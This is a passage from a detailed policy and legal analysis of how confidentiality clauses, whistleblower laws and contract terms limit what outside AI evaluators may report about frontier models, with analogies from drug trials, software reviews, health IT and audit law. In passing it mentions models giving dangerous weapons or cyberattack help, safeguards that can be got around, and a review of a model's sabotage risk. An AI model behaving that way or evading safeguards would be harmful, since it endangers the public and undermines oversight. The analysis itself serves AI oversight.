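The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported that a Senate vote to begin debate on the defence bill failed on 14 July by 50 to 46, over disputes unrelated to whistleblowers. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the whistleblower bill itself by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block.

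Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027. Democrats will then control both houses, and three of the bill's original sponsors are Democrats, so somebody will probably reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found that voters seemed to want action on AI but that its form remained unclear.

U.S. Congress' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, also included whistleblower protection, along with rules for independent audits. The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that the bill on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act, was waiting for a committee hearing in September and would replace state safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. If it also replaced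 SB 53's whistleblower section, employees in California could lose that protection unless Congress supplied a substitute.

U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would license independent verifiers to assess the largest developers, with federal rules for submitting their reports securely and protecting trade secrets. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately safe, unless it could show that it had identified the problem in a report and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer had failed to carry it out. This would give verifiers a strong reason to put finding D in writing. Because reporting would be part of their job, they would also have less need to act as whistleblowers.

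### Danger without a breach of law

Even if Congress extended protection to outside evaluators, many whistleblower laws would still not cover reports about an AI model that is dangerous but breaks no law. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, notes that traditional protections often cover only reports of conduct that is already illegal. Current and former OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees made the same complaint in a 2024 open letter, because many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

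Bullock and Arnold give the example of a company whose tests show that its new model, after some effort to defeat its safeguards, can plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its employees think are easy to get around, releases the model, and misdescribes the test results in public. A prosecutor might find a crime in this after a disaster, but until then it is very uncertain that the company has broken any law, so an employee who quietly told a government agency might have no remedy if fired.

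The Whistleblower Protection Act lets federal employees report a "substantial and specific danger" even when it breaks no law, and NIST's ARIA agreement preserves that right. Courts have been interpreting the phrase for three decades. An employee of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation could therefore rely on this standard, but a private evaluator testing the same model could not.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act uses the same phrase but adds a condition. It protects reports of a violation of federal law, or of "any failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. Gitau and colleagues want to delete the reference to a failure, because the whistleblower might have to show both that the danger existed and that the company responded poorly. The company could cite almost any response, even a cosmetic one, to argue that it had acted appropriately.

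The condition also affects timing for an evaluator. When a test first shows that a model can help with a biological weapon, the company has not yet had a chance to respond, so the condition is unlikely to be met. The bill therefore fits finding D, where the company ignored an urgent recommendation, better than finding A. Giving the company a chance to act first has some merit, but the bill does not specify how long the whistleblower should wait.

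A danger standard also creates some uncertainty. Bullock and Arnold expect that fears of highly speculative harms would probably not qualify. If an evaluator showed that a model correctly answered hard questions about weapons, the company could reply that a real attacker would fail at some later step. A reasonable-belief test helps because the evaluator would not have to prove that an attack would succeed.

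SB 53 sets a higher threshold than the federal bill. Gantt notes that a report about chatbots that foster emotional dependence and contribute to psychotic episodes would probably not describe a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, but would describe a substantial and specific danger to public health under the federal bill.

### Findings A and E under each law

| Law and status | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom |
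|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17, in force | Any individual | A possible breach of securities law | SEC staff |
| 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), in force | Any individual, against trade secret claims only | A suspected breach of any law | US federal, state or local officials, a lawyer, or a court under seal |
| California SB 53, in force | A developer's employees who handle critical safety risks | A breach of the act, or a danger from a catastrophic risk | The Attorney General, a federal authority, certain managers and colleagues |
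| New York Labor Law 740, in force | Employees and individual contractors | Their employer's breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger | A supervisor or public body |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, covering the AI Act since August 2026 | People who learn of a breach through work, including contractors' and suppliers' staff | A breach of the AI Act | An internal channel or an authority; the public in limited cases |
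| UK Employment Rights Act 1996, in force | Workers, including some supplied by a third party | A crime, a breach of legal duty, or a danger to health or safety | The person responsible, a lawyer, a listed regulator; others on stricter conditions |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, pending | Employees and contractors, against whoever pays them | A breach of federal law, a poor response to a danger, or a risk of AI theft | Federal agencies, law enforcement, Congress, managers |

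None of the US laws in the table reliably protects an American nonprofit's researcher against the developer if they tell a federal agency about finding A (dangerous help from an unreleased model). The securities rule doesn't cover this kind of finding, the trade secret immunity requires a suspected violation, and the other American laws don't cover the researcher's relationship with the developer. A consultant working directly for the developer in New York would have a reasonable case under section 740. A researcher in London could claim protection based on the danger to health, but mainly against their own employer. A researcher in the EU would need to connect the danger to a breach of the AI Act, which is difficult before the model's release.

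The law better protects a researcher who reports Finding E, where the evaluator's results contradict what the company told a regulator, because there is probably a violation to report. Knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime. The researcher could therefore send the results to that agency in confidence and be immune from trade secret claims, though not from a contract claim. If the company had made the same claim to investors, the researcher could also write to the SEC, and any attempt to use the NDA to stop the letter would violate Rule 21F-17.

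Whether a law overrides the clause could depend on which government the company misled. If the company misled California's government about catastrophic risk, it may have broken SB 53, but the pending federal bill covers only violations of federal law, so Gitau and colleagues would add AI-related state laws. If the company misled the EU's AI Office, the AI Act allows fines for supplying incorrect information, and the directive could protect both the researcher and the nonprofit. If the company misled the UK AI Security Institute in a voluntary exchange, the evaluator might have no clear violation to report.

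## How other industries limit secrecy about safety

Most whistleblower laws help people who have already decided to break a promise of secrecy. Some industries instead limit how much secrecy companies can demand from outsiders, and financial auditors sometimes have a duty to report. How much of this would work for AI depends on who the tester was, whether a regulator could act on a report, and whether publishing the finding could help someone do harm.

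| Industry | Who found the problem | A regulator to tell? | Could publishing help someone do harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trials | A hospital doctor, with company funding | Yes | Hardly ever |
| Consumer software | A magazine, with no contract to do the testing | No specialist regulator | Sometimes, if attackers can use the flaw |
| Health record software | Mainly the hospitals and doctors who use it | Yes | Sometimes, for the same reason |
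| Financial audit | An accounting firm that the company pays | Yes | Hardly ever |
| AI evaluation | An outside evaluator under contract, paid or unpaid | Depends on the country and the finding | Yes, for the details of findings A and B |

### A drug trial in Toronto

In the early 1990s Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, was studying deferiprone, a drug that removes the iron that builds up in patients who need regular transfusions. The manufacturer Apotex agreed to sponsor her research. Under a 1993 contract for one trial, Apotex controlled what she could disclose about the data until a year after the trial ended. University of Toronto policy allowed such terms.

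In early 1996 Olivieri concluded that the drug was losing its effect in some patients. Apotex disagreed and saw no need to tell them. The chair of the hospital's ethics board directed her to tell the patients. When she prepared to do so, Apotex ended both of her Toronto trials and threatened legal action if she told patients or anyone else.

The fullest account is *The Olivieri Report* (2001), from an inquiry that the Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT) set up. CAUT had already taken up Olivieri's case, but it agreed to stay out of the dispute until the inquiry finished. The inquiry concluded that an earlier review for the hospital, which had criticised Olivieri, had relied on false testimony.

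The inquiry found that Apotex's threats had very little legal basis. The risk had appeared in data from a second, long-term trial whose contract had no confidentiality clause. Daniel Soberman, a former law dean, also advised the inquiry that the clause in the first contract was void if it stopped a doctor from telling a patient about a material risk. The doctor would need a reasonable basis for her concern, but not proof.

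The threats still had an effect. Olivieri's lawyers, provided by a doctors' mutual defence organisation, told her to inform Apotex and wait for its reply before telling anyone else. They never argued that the contract didn't cover the data. In August 1996 the organisation agreed to support her if she warned Canada's drug regulator, but at first not if she warned other scientists. It changed its position after the regulator declined to promise that it would alert other countries where patients were taking the drug.

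In February 1997 Olivieri found that the drug might also worsen liver scarring. This time she told her patients and Apotex on the same day. But on her lawyers' advice she withdrew several summaries she had submitted to scientific conferences. Apotex did not sue her while these lawyers represented her, so the company delayed some of her warnings without having to defend its reading of the contract in court.

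An evaluator with several contracts could easily make the same mistake as Olivieri's lawyers, so it should record which contract covers each test. Soberman's argument is harder to apply to evaluators because it depends on a doctor's duty to patients, which evaluators don't have. An evaluator's findings could also show people how to cause harm, which isn't a risk when a doctor tells patients that a drug has stopped working.

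### What medical schools would sign

In 2001 the University of Toronto and its hospitals announced that they would no longer allow confidentiality clauses that could deter researchers from disclosing risks. An inquiry for the Canadian Association of University Teachers recommended that every university and public funder adopt such a rule, because otherwise companies could take their trials to more lenient institutions. AI developers can similarly choose outside evaluators who accept such clauses.

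In 2005 Mello, Clarridge and Studdert published a survey of research administrators at 107 American medical schools. More than 85% said their offices would reject a clinical trial contract that let the sponsor revise manuscripts or decide whether to publish the results. They were much more divided about data sharing: 41% would accept a contract that barred researchers from sharing data with third parties after the trial, 34% would refuse it, and the rest were unsure.

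Companies often keep some control over what clinical trial researchers publish. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) examined 647 trial protocols that ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada approved between 2000 and 2003. Of the 456 that mentioned a publication agreement, 393 (86%) let a company block a manuscript or at least review it. Only 39 placed no constraints on the researchers.

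These results don't directly contradict the American survey. They come from different countries, and the 86% combines vetoes with rights to comment, because the wording was often too ambiguous to tell them apart. A smaller Danish study that Kasenda and colleagues cite found that companies could have prevented publication in half of 88 trials.

The comparison between the protocols and the published articles may be the most useful result for AI. Of 25 articles that suggested the researchers had been free to publish, 18 had protocols that restricted publication. Readers therefore can't rely on a statement that an evaluator was "independent" unless they can see the contract.

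Researchers who have the right to publish may also lack access to the full data. Duke Health reported an earlier survey in which the median medical school said that only 1% of its agreements for multicentre trials guaranteed authors access to all the trial data. An AI evaluator could similarly be free to publish its own scores but unable to see the company's results from the same tests.

Even a contract that allows publication does not prevent a lawsuit. In September 2000 the company Immune Response brought a $7 million claim against the University of California at San Francisco, after researchers there published negative results for its experimental AIDS vaccine. The dispute ended only after the university filed a counterclaim arguing that the contract allowed publication.

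Most American and Canadian research universities now let sponsors delay publication only for a limited time, usually less than six months, according to *Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA*. The delay allows time to remove the sponsor's confidential information and prepare patent applications. Even six months would be a long delay for a finding about an AI model.

### A magazine's firewall test

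Software companies have also tried to stop their customers from publishing test results. Network Associates, which sold McAfee antivirus software, told customers on its disks and download page not to disclose benchmark results or publish reviews without its consent. In 1999 the online magazine Network World Fusion asked to review the company's Gauntlet firewall. The company refused, but the magazine reviewed it anyway, along with five other firewalls. Gauntlet did poorly, and the company quoted the restriction in its complaint.

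New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued the company. He argued that such clauses harm the public by censoring discussion of a product's flaws, according to Pinsent Masons' *New York sues for right to criticise McAfee software*. Spitzer won in January 2003, but on a much narrower ground.

The opinion, published on FindLaw as *The People of the State of New York v. Network Associates, Inc*, depends on the phrase "rules and regulations". The disks used that phrase for the ban on reviews and also told customers to read the licence agreement. The agreement contained no such ban and was, by its own terms, the whole contract, so customers could conclude that some outside law prohibited reviews. The judge held that the wording could deceive them, and that Spitzer didn't have to prove it had deceived anyone.

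The judge banned the wording and ordered Network Associates to notify the attorney general at least 30 days before it restricted reviews or test results again. She left open whether the company would have to pay penalties. The order applied only to Network Associates, even though the company had submitted other software makers' licences with similar bans on publishing benchmarks.

*Network Associates* is of very little use to a contracted evaluator, because an evaluator that negotiates a contract and signs a clear approval clause can't easily claim that the clause deceived it. The case is more relevant to finding B (dangerous help from a released model) if the evaluator tests the model as an ordinary customer and the developer's terms mislead customers about what they may publish.

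The wording that Network Associates adopted in July 2001 may be more useful than the ruling. In it, the company asked testers to get in touch before running benchmarks, to check that they had the right product and the current version, but did not require them to get approval to publish. A developer could reasonably ask the same of an evaluator, since results from an outdated model can mislead readers. But the attorney general produced a licence from September 2001 that still restricted publication of test results, so the new wording had not replaced the old ban everywhere.

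### Faults in health record software

Some makers of health record software used contracts that stopped hospitals and doctors from discussing its faults. Congress responded in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. *The Communications Condition of Certification* (2022), a fact sheet from the federal office for health information technology (ONC), explains that the act created seven conditions that developers of certified software must meet, including one that protects communications about the software.

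The rule, in eCFR's *§ 170.403 Communications*, lists six subjects on which a developer generally may not restrict communication:

- how usable the software is
- how well it exchanges data with other systems
- its security
- users' experiences with it
- how people have used it
- the developer's business practices in exchanging health data

People may disclose even confidential or proprietary information on these subjects for some purposes. They may make any disclosure the law requires, tell government agencies about cybersecurity threats and unlawful practices, and report unsafe conditions to agencies, accreditation bodies and patient safety organisations. They may also tell the certification authorities that a developer has broken the programme's rules.

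Developers may limit other communications, such as posts on a public forum. They may protect their intellectual property, but no more broadly than necessary, and may keep secret the parts of the software that users don't see. They may also limit what their own employees and contractors say, and may stop pre-release testers from disclosing what they learned only through that testing.

The limits on contractors and early testers, which seem to cover most AI evaluators, don't apply to the fully protected purposes. A contractor who finds a security flaw in unreleased record software may therefore report it to a government agency, even if the developer can stop the contractor from telling a newspaper.

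If AI had a similar rule with a suitable list of subjects, an evaluator could report finding A (dangerous help from an unreleased model) to an agency, but the developer could still keep it out of the press. The same would be true of finding B for a paid evaluator, because the developer could still restrict what its contractors said publicly after release. An unpaid evaluator might argue that it was not a contractor and could publish B once the model was on sale. Finding C (a changed risk threshold in an internal draft) would remain secret unless the list included the developer's decisions about risk.

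The rule also makes some allowance for the risk that publishing a flaw in hospital software could help an attacker. The developer may restrict public disclosure of a flaw in a part that users don't see, but it may not stop anyone from reporting the flaw to a government agency. An AI rule could treat instructions for getting past a safety filter the same way.

The rule can be enforced without a doctor winning a lawsuit. A developer may not enforce a contract term that breaks the rule, and must remove the term when it next changes or renews the contract. Until then, it must notify the other party every year that it won't enforce the term. Under a companion rule, *§ 170.406 Attestations*, developers must also declare to the government that they comply. According to eCFR, serious violations of the programme can lead to suspension, loss of certification or a ban.

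Developers have at least responded in writing. For example, ModMed's *Communication Condition of Certification Notice* tells customers that the company may restrict these communications only as the rule allows. No one seems to have published a measurement of whether doctors now report more faults or whether developers fix them sooner. An American AI developer doesn't need a comparable certificate to sell a model, so Congress would have to create the penalty as well as the rule.

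### Auditors with a duty to report

Financial auditors resemble the auditors in the White House accord more closely than the doctors or software users do. The company pays them, they see its internal records, and they report to a committee of its board. But section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, can also require them to go to a regulator. The procedure in U.S. Code's *§ 78j–1* has four steps:

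1. An auditor who finds signs of an illegal act tells management and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows, unless the act is clearly inconsequential.
2. The auditor reports to the full board if the act materially affects the accounts, the company hasn't taken timely and appropriate action, and this failure is likely to justify a non-standard audit report or the auditor's resignation.
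3. The board has one business day to notify the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice.
4. If the auditor doesn't receive the copy in time, it must give the SEC its own report within one more business day. Resigning doesn't remove this duty.

No private party can sue the auditor over the findings it reports to the SEC under this procedure. An auditor that deliberately fails to report can face a civil penalty. The law also makes a committee of independent directors, instead of management, responsible for hiring and paying the auditor. This makes it harder for managers to punish criticism, although the committee can still choose another firm next time.

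The accord's published commitment includes the report to a board committee but none of the later steps. A similar duty for AI evaluators would suit finding D (an urgent recommendation that the company ignored), because it would give the board a deadline and then send the matter to an agency. Brundage and colleagues also propose sending unredacted audit reports to boards and, in some cases, regulators. Because these reports would not be public, they could include details that might help an attacker.

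But section 10A applies only to illegal acts, so a rule copied directly from it would work better for finding E, where the evaluator's results contradict what the company told a regulator, than for finding A.

Auditors and boards rarely reach the last two steps. The SEC's *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request; Reinstatement without Change* (2025) put the number of reports at fewer than ten a year. The GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003), a review by Congress's audit office, found that reports had named only 29 companies in roughly the first seven years. The SEC had brought actions against 8 of them, was investigating another 10, and had closed the other 11 cases without formal action, sometimes because the company had fixed the problem after talking to the SEC.

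The congressman who requested the review, John Dingell, called the numbers "abysmal" in a letter that the Committee on Energy and Commerce Democrats published. The small number of reports could also mean that the procedure works, if boards correct problems because they know the auditor must otherwise go to the SEC. But GAO noted that by May 2003 the SEC had brought seven actions against auditors for failing to report likely illegal acts, so some auditors stayed silent when they should have reported.

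The procedure starts only when an auditor concludes that an illegal act is likely, so a firm that wants to keep its client has a reason to delay or avoid that conclusion. An AI evaluator would have the same incentive if its duty to report depended on its own judgement that a danger was serious. A fixed trigger, such as a company's failure to answer an urgent recommendation within 14 days, would leave the evaluator less discretion, but it could still avoid the duty by not marking the recommendation as urgent.

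## How drafters narrow the clause

Medical researchers and users of health record software got narrower clauses partly because universities and Congress insisted on them. AI evaluators mostly have to negotiate for theirs, and a company's lawyer can give several good reasons for keeping the definition of confidential information broad.

### The companies' case for breadth

The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. A company that shows an outsider something its NDA doesn't cover may therefore lose trade secret protection for it. Convolve lost several claims because it failed to confirm in writing that the information was confidential. A catch-all definition of confidential information avoids this mistake.

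Nobody can list in advance everything an evaluator will see. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues for giving evaluators much deeper access, but accepts that people working in a company's offices are likely to come across sensitive information by accident. Reuters reported that six METR employees now have office space and company hardware at Anthropic. They could overhear conversations that a list written before they arrived would not cover.

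Results on unfinished models can mislead. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, argues that open-ended tests are most valuable on models that are released or nearly ready, because results on earlier models may reflect quirks of development. An early version may be weaker than the final one, as was the version of GPT-4 that ARC tested, or it may do something alarming that the developer fixes before launch.

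Some findings would help attackers, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that detailed documentation of a model's safeguards could help people get around them.

Companies also worry about leaks. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI feared that embedded staff could take proprietary information to rivals. Evaluators can also be hacked. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key it used to run public models, and in May they tried to reach internal data through a part of its system it had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses.

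### Which of these concerns need a broad definition

Confidential information is hard to list in full in advance, which justifies a broad definition, but only for information that passes from the company to the evaluator. A broad definition matters most when evaluators work in the company's offices. Someone who tests a model through an interface sees little except its answers, so a list would usually be enough. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends giving assessors only the minimum information they need, which leaves less to protect.

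Trade secret law doesn't require the definition of confidential information to cover the evaluator's conclusions. A promise to keep source code secret protects the code even if the evaluator is free to say the model is dangerous. A test result can contain a secret, such as a number that would let a competitor work out the model's size, but the company can delete that number.

The concern about unfinished models justifies a delay and a clear label saying which version the evaluator tested. It doesn't justify permanent secrecy.

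Hazardous details need lasting secrecy, but OpenAI's researcher form doesn't reliably provide it. Even where its two-year limit applies, a weapon recipe may be just as dangerous after the two years are up.

A broad definition does very little against hackers, and there are more direct ways to stop evaluators from taking secrets to rivals. Reuters reports that measures under discussion include having company staff observe embedded teams and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds its model architecture from METR's team, partly because evaluators may work for other companies. The team's work is also closed to METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. Charnock and colleagues add cooling-off periods before an evaluator can join a competitor, and limits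 on taking copies out of the building. None of these measures restricts what an evaluator may say about a model's dangers.

### Changing what the clause covers

A closed list protects only the kinds of information it names. Anthropic's agreement with METR similarly limits redactions to narrow categories that the two sides fixed in advance. Charnock and colleagues describe four categories that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed: information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party.

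The phrase "commercially sensitive" is the weak point, because almost any bad news is commercially sensitive for a company that is preparing to sell shares to the public. Finding C (a changed risk threshold in an internal draft) could easily fall into that category. A list that names model weights, training methods and source code is harder to interpret broadly, but it can go out of date, because a developer may invent something valuable that the list doesn't mention.

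A marking rule protects only the information a company has labeled confidential, so the company has to identify its secrets one at a time. For its own internal security, METR prefixes Slack channels and documents with one of six confidentiality levels, so staff don't have to remember how secret something is. METR's default is the opposite of a marking rule's, because staff can't share a document externally unless somebody has explicitly marked it for sharing.

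After *Convolve*, companies have good reason to resist a requirement that confidential material be marked. Evaluators might also gain less from it than they expect, because stamping a page is easy and a cautious legal department may stamp every one. Conversations can't be stamped, so the contract would need a rule, like the one in *Convolve*, for confirming spoken secrets in writing.

A reasonableness test covers information that the evaluator should have understood to be confidential. OpenAI already uses one with its business customers. With evaluators, such a test would protect an overheard remark about a new training method but not trivial information. But an evaluator has to guess what a judge would consider reasonable. A nonprofit that can't afford a lawsuit will probably treat every doubtful case as secret, so the test would restrict it almost as much as a catch-all definition. The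 contract could reduce the guesswork by giving examples.

The most effective change is to put evaluation results in a separate category, outside the definition of confidential information. NIST's ARIA agreement does this for chatbot tests. Anthropic has done something comparable with data about how people use its models. It let three outside research groups, including METR, run studies with a tool designed to protect users' privacy, then released the aggregate data from each project.

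The boundary is less clear when an evaluator bases a result on the company's private figures. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version that METR read. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

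METR calculated the 1.97 figure, so it looks like METR's own result, but a number that precise might let readers work back to Anthropic's figures. A contract could treat the conclusion ("roughly two") as the evaluator's result and the inputs as the company's information. The two sides might still disagree about whether the evaluator can publish the exact number, but the company couldn't suppress the conclusion.

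### Setting an end date

Time limits are simple, but the period has to suit the information. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want conclusions to lapse automatically once the main assumptions behind them no longer hold. The two-year term in OpenAI's researcher form would therefore keep many results confidential until they were out of date. A limit of about three months would suit results better, while model weights and training methods could stay secret for as long as they remain valuable. The period for results should start when the evaluator reports them to the company, since the company never "disclosed" them to the evaluator.

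Another option is to release findings when the model launches. This addresses the complaint about unfinished models and informs the public when they first face the risk. But it leaves the timing to the company, and some models never launch. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model intended only for internal use can go without outside evaluation if a planned release triggers the testing. Under OpenAI's current terms, Transluce can't publish results on such models.

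Combining the two tools solves most of this. The evaluator could publish at launch or after a fixed number of days, whichever came first. The contract should also treat the release of any later version as a launch, or the company could argue that it never released the exact snapshot the evaluator tested.

### Review without a veto

Under a limited review, the company may delete its secrets from the report by a deadline but can't block the report. Charnock and colleagues recommend a version in which the evaluator keeps editorial control. Citing the AI Evaluator Forum, they treat this control as a minimum condition of independence. The other conditions are that evaluators disclose conflicts of interest, avoid significant commercial ties to the company and take no payment that depends on the outcome. *AI Evaluator Forum*, Transluce's invitation to the launch, describes the forum as a network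 of independent evaluation organisations.

The companies have moved in this direction. Reuters' sources said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October 2026, and that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had shifted by 8 October. OpenAI told Reuters it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Apollo Research's terms, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

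That last condition is hard to enforce because a company that dislikes a finding can usually give another reason for deleting it. Requiring the company to name the category that justifies each deletion would help. The deadline also needs a consequence, such as allowing the evaluator to publish if the company hasn't replied in time.

Apollo also agreed not to publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This guards against gossip and honest mistakes. But a conversation may be an evaluator's only evidence that managers ignored an urgent recommendation (finding D), and OpenAI could keep that out of the report by declining to attest. Apollo can then say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, so readers would at least know that something was missing.

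Requiring notice instead of approval narrows the clause further, because the company sees the text but cannot control it. METR did this in its four-company pilot, where a week's notice was enough for small corrections. But this applied only to METR's use of non-public facts the companies had already cleared. Brundage and colleagues also want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions.

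Anthropic still reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators it hasn't worked with. It told Reuters that it does so while new evaluators learn how its models operate and establish a working relationship. A new evaluator is probably more likely to make mistakes or accidentally reveal a secret. But a probation period should have an end date, and Anthropic has said only that it will consider expanding SecureBio's publication rights after the current review.

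If a company insists on a veto, the evaluator could ask for the exit clause that Charnock and colleagues discuss. Under this clause, the company could block the findings, but the evaluator could still disclose the purpose and dates of the work. They acknowledge that this would keep adverse findings from the public. It would still be better than letting a company withdraw without any disclosure, because outsiders could see how many reports were blocked and by which companies.

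Whatever deletions the review allows, the evaluator can tell readers whether they matter. In the "redaction summary statement" of its pilot report, METR wrote that, except where the report noted otherwise, "there was no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". METR (2026) also read Anthropic's full report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed the redactions by four criteria, including their scope.

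Readers have to trust the evaluator's judgement about what is important, and METR admits that it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions in the pilot. A statement about redactions also doesn't cover evidence that the company never put in the report. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, for example, Anthropic hadn't asked METR to comment on any particular redactions. But Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. A contract should therefore let the evaluator comment on omissions as well as redactions.

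### A separate rule for hazardous details

The Canadian AI Safety Institute has argued for being as open as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods while withholding a few kinds of detail. According to UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, these include sensitive chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear details, cybersecurity datasets, and insights into defeating a model's safeguards. Evaluators have their own reasons to keep such details secret, since publishing them could help attackers and make the tests less reliable. A model that has seen the questions during training may get a misleadingly high score.

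There is no settled international rule on sharing findings. The Canadian institute belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which is made up of government bodies from nine countries and the EU. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) describes the network as working towards shared ways to evaluate advanced AI. UK AISI's account of one of the network's discussions says that what evaluators should share is an open question. The Frontier Model Forum also lists protocols for sharing findings among the things the industry still has to develop.

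A separate rule would keep the hazardous method secret but let the evaluator publish that the danger exists. For finding A (dangerous help from an unreleased model), the evaluator could write that the model helps with a step at which amateurs usually fail, without naming the step. The company might object that even this would show attackers which model to try. That objection is strongest for finding B, where the model is already on sale, and it justifies a short delay in publication while the company repairs the safeguards.

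The two sides may also disagree about what is hazardous. A company could label every embarrassing transcript hazardous, and an evaluator could underestimate how much a detail would help an expert. The two sides could name a specialist in advance to settle such disputes within a few days.

### The clause redrafted

The following wording combines these tools. It replaces both the catch-all definition and the approval rule in OpenAI's supplier form.

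1. The evaluator will keep secret the company's non-public information about model weights, architecture, training data and methods, source code, computing power, security measures, customers and legal advice.
2. Anything else non-public that the evaluator sees or hears at the company stays secret for 30 days. It stays secret after that only if the company explains in writing how it would help a competitor or an attacker.
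3. The evaluator's methods, results, conclusions and recommendations are not the company's confidential information. The evaluator may reuse them in other work. It may publish them when the company releases any version of the model, or 90 days after reporting them to the company, whichever comes first.
4. On the same dates, the evaluator may publish the fact that the company changed a safety threshold or did not follow a recommendation. The text of internal drafts stays secret.
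5. Details that would materially help someone cause serious harm stay secret indefinitely, whoever produced them. The evaluator may still say that the danger exists and how serious it is.
6. The evaluator will send the company any report 14 days before publication, or 30 days if it reveals an unrepaired danger in a released model. The company may correct facts and delete only what this clause keeps secret, giving the reason for each deletion. If it does not reply in time, the evaluator may publish.
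7. The evaluator may say what kind of information the company deleted or left out, and whether it matters to the conclusions.
8. No other term of this contract requires the company's approval for a publication.

Items 1 and 2 keep most of the breadth that companies can justify. Under them, an overheard remark is secret from the start, and a new invention can stay secret even if nobody thought to list it. The 90 days in item 3 come from software security, where researchers commonly give a company that long to fix a flaw before publishing the flaw.

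Items 6 and 7 resemble terms that Anthropic has given METR and OpenAI has given Apollo Research. Items 3 and 4 would be harder to obtain. OpenAI's refusal to let Transluce publish results on internal models suggests that it would resist a 90-day limit. Companies may also say that employees will stop writing frank drafts if an evaluator can report that a threshold changed. That concern is fair, so item 4 keeps the drafts secret and covers only what the company decided.

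### Findings A to D under the new wording

All four findings needed OpenAI's permission and approval under the supplier form. The redraft lets the evaluator publish the main point of each one.

| Finding | What the evaluator may publish | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| **A.** Dangerous help from an unreleased model | That the model gives such help and how serious it is, at launch or after 90 days | The prompts, the answers and the step they help with |
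| **B.** The same help from a released model | The same facts, after a review of up to 30 days | The same details |
| **C.** A changed risk threshold in an internal draft | That the company changed the threshold, and when, at launch or after 90 days | The wording of the draft |
| **D.** An urgent recommendation that the company ignored | The recommendation and the company's inaction, immediately after review if the model is on sale, otherwise at launch or after 90 days | Any hazardous details in the recommendation |

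The redraft is stricter about hazardous details than OpenAI's researcher form for A and B. It keeps those details secret indefinitely, while the researcher form allows their disclosure immediately for B and after at most two years for A, unless they are a trade secret. C changes the most, because both of OpenAI's forms treat it simply as information about the company.

Suppose the company accepts the first five items but keeps the supplier form's requirement of written approval before "any publication or disclosure". The evaluator again needs approval to publish A, B, C or D, and the company can refuse all four even though the definition is narrower.

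Removing the approval rule alone doesn't work either, because the duty of secrecy still covers the evaluator's work product. In some contracts that duty is the only obstacle. In one contract seen by Reuters, evaluators need the company's consent to publish confidential information, so narrowing the definition of that term would help by itself. An evaluator's lawyer should first check whether the approval rule covers every publication or only confidential information. If it covers every publication and the company will agree to only two changes, the evaluator should ask for items 3 and 8 together.

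## Whether regulator and whistleblower carve-outs belong in the definition

The redrafted clause sets dates for publishing results, but it doesn't settle whether the evaluator may tell a government agency sooner. It also indefinitely withholds the hazardous details of finding A (dangerous help from an unreleased model) from everyone, including officials who might need them to check the danger. It doesn't let the evaluator show a regulator the company documents behind finding E, where the evaluator's results contradict what the company told that regulator.

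A carve-out for whistleblowing and reports to regulators could go inside the definition of confidential information, outside it, or partly in each. The choice can determine whether an evaluator may also give a newspaper the information it gives a regulator.

### Inside the definition

The argument for an exclusion in the definition is that it limits every clause that uses the defined term. The duties of secrecy, non-use and return may all apply to "Confidential Information", and so may the approval rule. If the definition excludes something, none of these provisions applies to it. If the drafter instead writes a permission into the duty of secrecy, they have to address the other provisions one by one and may miss one.

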